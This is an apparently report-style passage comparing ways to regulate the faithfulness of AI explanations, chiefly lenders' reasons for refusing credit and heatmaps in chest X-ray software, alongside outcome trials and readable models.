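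When a lender relies on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the key factors that lowered the score, normally no more than four, in order of importance.

These methods assume that each factor has its own points, which isn't true of a neural network. A lender that uses a neural network has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP. The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results, but it doesn't explain how to show that results are similar when there are no points to compare them with.

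In Circular 2022-03, published in May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even when they use a complex algorithm. It added in a footnote that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate that the approximation is accurate. That may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret, in which case a lender couldn't lawfully use those models to refuse credit.

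The bureau's statement comes closer than any other official statement described here to requiring proof of faithfulness. It would also require that proof separately for each model, since an approximation that is accurate for last year's model may not be for its replacement. But the bureau did not specify a test or how accurate the approximation must be. A lender could report that its SHAP scores add up correctly and call that validation, despite Bilodeau and colleagues' findings.

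The circular never had the force of law, and it may since have been withdrawn. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender would need to check that list and any later notices before relying on the footnote. Even without the circular, the statute and Regulation B require lenders to give accurate reasons. An applicant can sue over a false reason for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, even if the lender was right to refuse the loan. However, an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has little cause to suspect it, and would probably need a court order to see how the model treated the application.

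## How a testing requirement could be worded, and the alternatives to it

How lawmakers word a testing requirement would affect what makers test and whether they keep showing explanations. Suppose a hospital is buying software that looks for collapsed lungs on the chest X-rays of adults and children and displays a Grad-CAM heatmap with each result. During the day, the software moves suspicious X-rays up the queue for radiologists, who rarely open the heatmaps. At night, junior emergency doctors use the result and the heatmap to decide whether to treat a patient before a radiologist is available.

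### Four rules for one product

| Wording | Draft rule | What the maker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A maker must publish its explanation method and settings and the result of every test of its explanations, or state that it has run none. | Publish the results it already has |
| Proof of claims | A maker may claim that an explanation has a quality only if tests of the same model in the same domain support the claim. | Test whatever it claims |
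| Pass mark | A maker may show explanations only if at least 90% of them pass an approved faithfulness test for each model and domain. | Test 61 X-rays of adults and 61 of children for every new version |
| Reliance | If clinicians rely on an explanation to catch a product's errors, the maker must show that they catch more errors with it than without it. | Run a trial with about 770 readings of X-rays that the software got wrong |

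The pass-mark figure allows two failures in each set of 61. The trial figure assumes that the heatmap raises the share of errors that doctors catch from 50% to 60%.

Disclosure costs makers almost nothing, and they could use the scorecard that Lago and colleagues designed as the form. An inspector can easily check that a scorecard exists, but not that it includes every test. Elangovan and Ting point out that a maker could report InceptionV3's result under LayerCAM and leave out its lower result under Grad-CAM++. Requiring makers to register each test before running it, as researchers do with clinical trials, would make such omissions harder. A disclosure rule would help the hospital's buyers compare products, but it would do little for the emergency doctors, because a maker that had run no tests could comply by saying so and the doctors would see the same heatmap as before.

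Under the proof-of-claims rule, the maker's testing costs depend on how much it claims. To say that the heatmap shows the area the software used, the maker would have to cover the highlighted areas and check whether the results change. To say that the heatmap helps doctors catch errors, it would need a trial. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) supports the principle behind this rule, that claims about explanations should match the evidence. It treats faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties that each need evidence.

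Regulators often compare makers' claims with their evidence, so they could enforce this rule without new skills. But a maker could avoid the rule by deleting the word "explains" from its brochure and calling the heatmap a "visual aid", while still implying the same claim. The rule should therefore treat a heatmap displayed beside a result as a claim that the highlighted area affected the result. The rule would set no minimum score. If covering the area changed the result for 55% of the test X-rays, the maker could still show the heatmap, as long as it gave that figure and didn't imply a better one.

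A pass mark looks easy to enforce, because a product either reaches 90% or doesn't. Testing heatmaps is also cheap, since software can cover the highlighted area and rerun the network without a clinician. Even with four new versions a year, the maker would need only 488 test results. Testing written explanations would cost far more if clinicians had to judge them.

The hard part is choosing the test. For chains of thought, the best test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined scored a faithful chain above an unfaithful one only about 70% of the time, which is too unreliable for deciding whether a product may show its reasoning. For heatmaps, a maker could pass a simple covering test by enlarging the highlighted area to half the X-ray. Covering that much would nearly always change the result, but the heatmap would tell a doctor very little.

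Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), raise a different objection. If regulators approved only models with reasonably faithful explanations, makers would have to use models that a simpler model can approximate. That could keep the most accurate models off the market, especially for images and genetic sequences. The draft rule avoids this problem because it applies only to explanations that a maker chooses to show. If the heatmap for an accurate network failed the test, the maker could still sell the network without it.

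The reliance rule is the only one of the four that always requires evidence about the emergency doctors' decisions. It wouldn't require a trial for the daytime queue, where nobody uses the heatmap to check anything. A small company might struggle to recruit enough doctors for the night-time trial.

This rule is also the hardest to enforce, because someone has to decide whether clinicians rely on the explanation. The maker could print "not for verifying results" in the instructions even if a hospital relied on its night doctors to use the explanation that way. A regulator would have to check how hospitals actually use the explanation, for instance by finding out who acts on the results before a radiologist sees the X-ray. The maker could also fill the trial with obvious errors, so the test cases should be a random sample of the software's real mistakes.

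The proof-of-claims and reliance rules would work well together. The hospital would get a measured description of the heatmap and evidence that it helps the doctors on night duty, and the maker would have to run only one trial.

### Whether makers would remove their explanations

British and American device law doesn't require the maker to display a heatmap, so the maker could avoid a pass mark or a trial by removing the heatmap. The emergency doctors would then see only a result such as "collapsed lung: 92%". Patients would benefit if the heatmap had been misleading, but an expensive trial could also lead makers to remove helpful heatmaps. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without them, whether or not the model was biased.

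*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) describes the lack of explanations as one of the main barriers to using AI in clinics, so a maker that removed them might lose sales. Some makers also have legal reasons to keep them. American decision-support software that works from clinical notes avoids FDA review only if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations, and American lenders have to give reasons for refusing a loan. Makers have no such legal reason to keep heatmaps, so they are more likely to remove those than written reasons.

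A regulator could reduce the incentive to remove heatmaps. It could require the maker of a product that already displays them to show, before removing them, that doctors catch as many errors without them. The maker would then need a trial whether it kept the heatmaps or removed them. The regulator could also require makers to keep producing heatmaps for assessors, even if doctors no longer see them. An assessor might notice, for instance, that software for detecting collapsed lungs relies on chest drains, which doctors insert after they have made the diagnosis.

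Proof of claims is less likely to lead to removal. A maker with a mediocre heatmap can keep it and make a modest claim.

### Elangovan and Ting's proposals

Elangovan and Ting combine disclosure with retesting. They want makers to name the attribution method and validate the device again after a change, and regulators to check that hospitals have the approved method. Their example is a device cleared with Grad-CAM that runs LayerCAM in hospitals, so doctors see heatmaps no regulator has assessed. They cite the FDA's requirements for locking an algorithm as a precedent, and suggest naming the attribution method in change control plans.

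An inspector could easily check the method by running 20 stored X-rays through the hospital's copy of the software and comparing the heatmaps with those in the application. Grad-CAM involves no randomness, so the two sets should match almost exactly. But besides naming the method, the application would have to specify the layer Grad-CAM reads from and the threshold for highlighting, because both affect what a doctor sees.

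The trigger for retesting in Elangovan and Ting's proposals is too narrow, because a maker could retrain its network, keep the approved method and never test the new heatmaps. In their own experiment, the heatmaps changed when the networks trained further, even though the method stayed the same. The rule should also cover changes to the network.

They also have proposals for other groups. Journals would require researchers to test claims about explanations with at least two methods that rest on different mathematics. Hospitals choosing between equally accurate networks would prefer those whose heatmaps stay stable under several methods. Benchmarks would penalise networks whose scores depend on the method, using the variance of the scores:

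penalty = average of (score under each method − mean score)²

InceptionV3, with overlaps of 0.777 and 0.643, would get a penalty of 0.0045, and DenseNet201, with 0.699 and 0.690, a penalty of 0.00002. However, a network that scored 0.1 under both methods would get no penalty, so a hospital shouldn't choose a network by the penalty alone.

Elangovan and Ting answer three objections, one of which is that a single method is enough if the maker picks the right one for its network and task. They reply that there are no agreed criteria for picking it, and that Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging out of convention. This is a good reason to require makers to justify their choice, but a weaker reason to test several methods on a product that displays only one, because doctors will never see the other heatmaps.

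Another objection is that changes in explanations don't matter if predictions stay accurate. Elangovan and Ting reply that unstable explanations undermine clinicians' trust. They cite Babic and colleagues and *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) as treating trustworthy explanations as a prerequisite for clinical use. But both cited papers argue against requiring explanations, so they support the objection better than the reply.

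The remaining objection is that attribution methods measure different things, so disagreement between them is normal and informative. Elangovan and Ting partly agree, but say this helps their case, because a result from one method then can't support a general claim about stability. They are right about that, and naming the method in the claim would solve the problem.

### Relying on outcome validation

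Ghassemi and colleagues and Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on whether a product works, and to leave explanations optional. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reports that Ghassemi and colleagues want validation in as many different populations as possible, to show that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately. Babic and colleagues want more well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices, to show how a device performs when its intended users operate it. They compare such a device to a drug, which doctors can reasonably prescribe because experts have tested it, even though many of them know little about the trials.

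Babic and colleagues mainly criticize methods that fit a second, simpler model to the first. The simpler model can't match the first perfectly, or there would be no difference between them. They say these methods give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false sense that they know how the system works. Grad-CAM takes its scores from the network itself, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. But heatmaps have a different problem, which Holm calls the interpretability gap. They show which area mattered but not what about it mattered, so doctors tend to assume that the software relied on the same features they would have.

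*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns of the opposite danger, that doctors may reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. It argues that trust should rest on rigorous validation and on studies of how a model affects decisions. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) also asks for evidence of AI's benefits, safety and wider consequences.

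A Swedish mammography trial is an example of outcome validation. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers.

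| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20% in these cancers, and it did, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers.

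None of the outcomes Gommers and colleagues list concerns explanations, but the trial still answered the question that matters most to patients. Its results also include the effect of any over-reliance by the radiologists, which no heatmap score could have shown. Accuracy also seems to carry over better than explanation quality does. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 cases and reports that an AI system maintained its performance in all five screening services, despite differences in patients and clinical practice.

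The best reply to this view is that trials miss rare failures. About 53,000 women had AI-supported screening, and the published rates imply about 420 cancers among them. Suppose the software fails on an unusual breast implant that 1% of the women have. Only about four of the cancers would be in that group, and missing all four would lower the detection rate by at most one percentage point, well within the trial's margin of error. If tests had shown the heatmaps to be faithful, an assessor who saw them repeatedly highlight the implant might find the fault before release.

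Trials are also slow. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. The trial used Transpara version 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). A maker can't assume the result holds for a later version, so outcome validation has a carry-over problem too. The problem is smaller than for explanations, because the maker can at least check a new version's accuracy on stored mammograms.

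Few makers could run a trial of this size. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even among the first 80,033 women, the rise in detection from 5.1 to 6.1 cancers per 1,000 was not statistically significant. *AI in Medicine* (2025) cites a review that found only 86 randomised trials in the field, more than two-thirds of which were too small or had questionable methods. Requiring a strong trial for every product would therefore be a much bigger change than requiring tests of explanations.

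Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between thorough evaluation and explainable models a false dichotomy. Trial participants often differ from ordinary patients, and explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. Cinà and colleagues also think the interpretability gap mainly affects images. A doctor can't tell which feature of a patch of pixels a network used, but can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction. They doubt that explanation methods are mature enough for strict requirements, so they would let makers choose a method and have them justify the choice.

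Holm argues that accuracy isn't enough when a decision depends on the patient's values. If software recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, she can't learn from its record of accuracy why this is better than the alternatives. But a false reason could lead her to consent to the wrong operation, so the example also supports testing explanations. Holm also defends simplified explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law. This comparison supports testing too, because scientists can rely on that law because they have tested where it holds.

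One trial can combine the two approaches. Babic and colleagues want to test devices with their intended users, who will see any explanations the devices display. Stan and colleagues recommend comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. A maker that added a group without explanations to its trial would learn whether the device works and whether the explanations help.

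### Using models that people can read

A maker could avoid after-the-fact explanations by using a model that people can read, such as a points score or a short decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019. According to Holm, she objects that after-the-fact explanations must be wrong because they misrepresent how the model reaches its output. A readable model is its own explanation, so the maker has no separate one to test for faithfulness.

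Cinà and colleagues agree that makers should choose a simple, readable model whenever possible. They cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already use. Babic and colleagues exempt readable models from their main criticism. They would prefer one for allocating scarce dialysis machines, even if it were less accurate, because patients should be able to see that the procedure is fair.

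The strongest objection to readable models is that they do badly at some tasks. They work best when there are relatively few inputs and each one means something, which isn't true of the pixels in an X-ray. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, a neural network misses 50 and a readable model misses 120. If doctors catch 30% of the network's misses, 35 patients remain undiagnosed. To leave only 35 undiagnosed with the readable model, doctors would have to catch 85 of its 120 misses, or about 71%.

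Being able to read a model may not help people catch its errors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a study in which people were less likely to notice obvious errors when a model showed its formula than when it gave no explanation. The maker of a readable model could skip the faithfulness tests, but the reliance rule would still require a trial.

Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change a model's inputs and see how the output changes. For example, a doctor and the parents of a baby at risk of extremely premature birth could explore how uncertain facts affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. Such a tool shows how the model actually responds, because each new output comes from the model itself. It suits a model with a dozen inputs much better than one that reads X-rays.

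### Accepting evidence for a class of models

Regulators could instead accept evidence about a whole class of products and test a few of them as a check. Medical device regulation offers a precedent. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A maker could argue that explanations don't need stricter treatment than the devices themselves. It could also cite Klein and colleagues, who found fairly stable rankings of attribution methods within one kind of data, and Mayne and colleagues, who found that self-explanations helped to predict the behaviour of all 18 language models they tested. Sharing evidence would also help small companies, and hospitals that build their own models.

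A related proposal would regulate some models by where they come from. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. But a model's origin is a poor way to define a class for explanations, because two hospitals could choose different networks and attribution methods.

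Spot checks work badly when products within a class vary widely. Suppose 4 products in a class of 20 have poor explanations. A regulator that tests 3 products at random has about a 51% chance of finding at least one of the 4. Raising that chance to 95% would take 10 tests, half the class, and on average those tests would find only 2 of the 4.

A narrower class doesn't necessarily vary less. Arun and colleagues got very different heatmaps from two copies of the same network design, and Young's hint tests showed large differences between language models from the same family. A regulator could therefore let makers rely on shared evidence only after they had tested around 20 products in the class and shown that the scores were close together.

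As with the hospital's domains, a standard deviation of 2 points might be small enough to accept an untested product for the daytime X-ray queue, but with a standard deviation of 10 points, the heatmaps that the emergency doctors use at night would need their own test.
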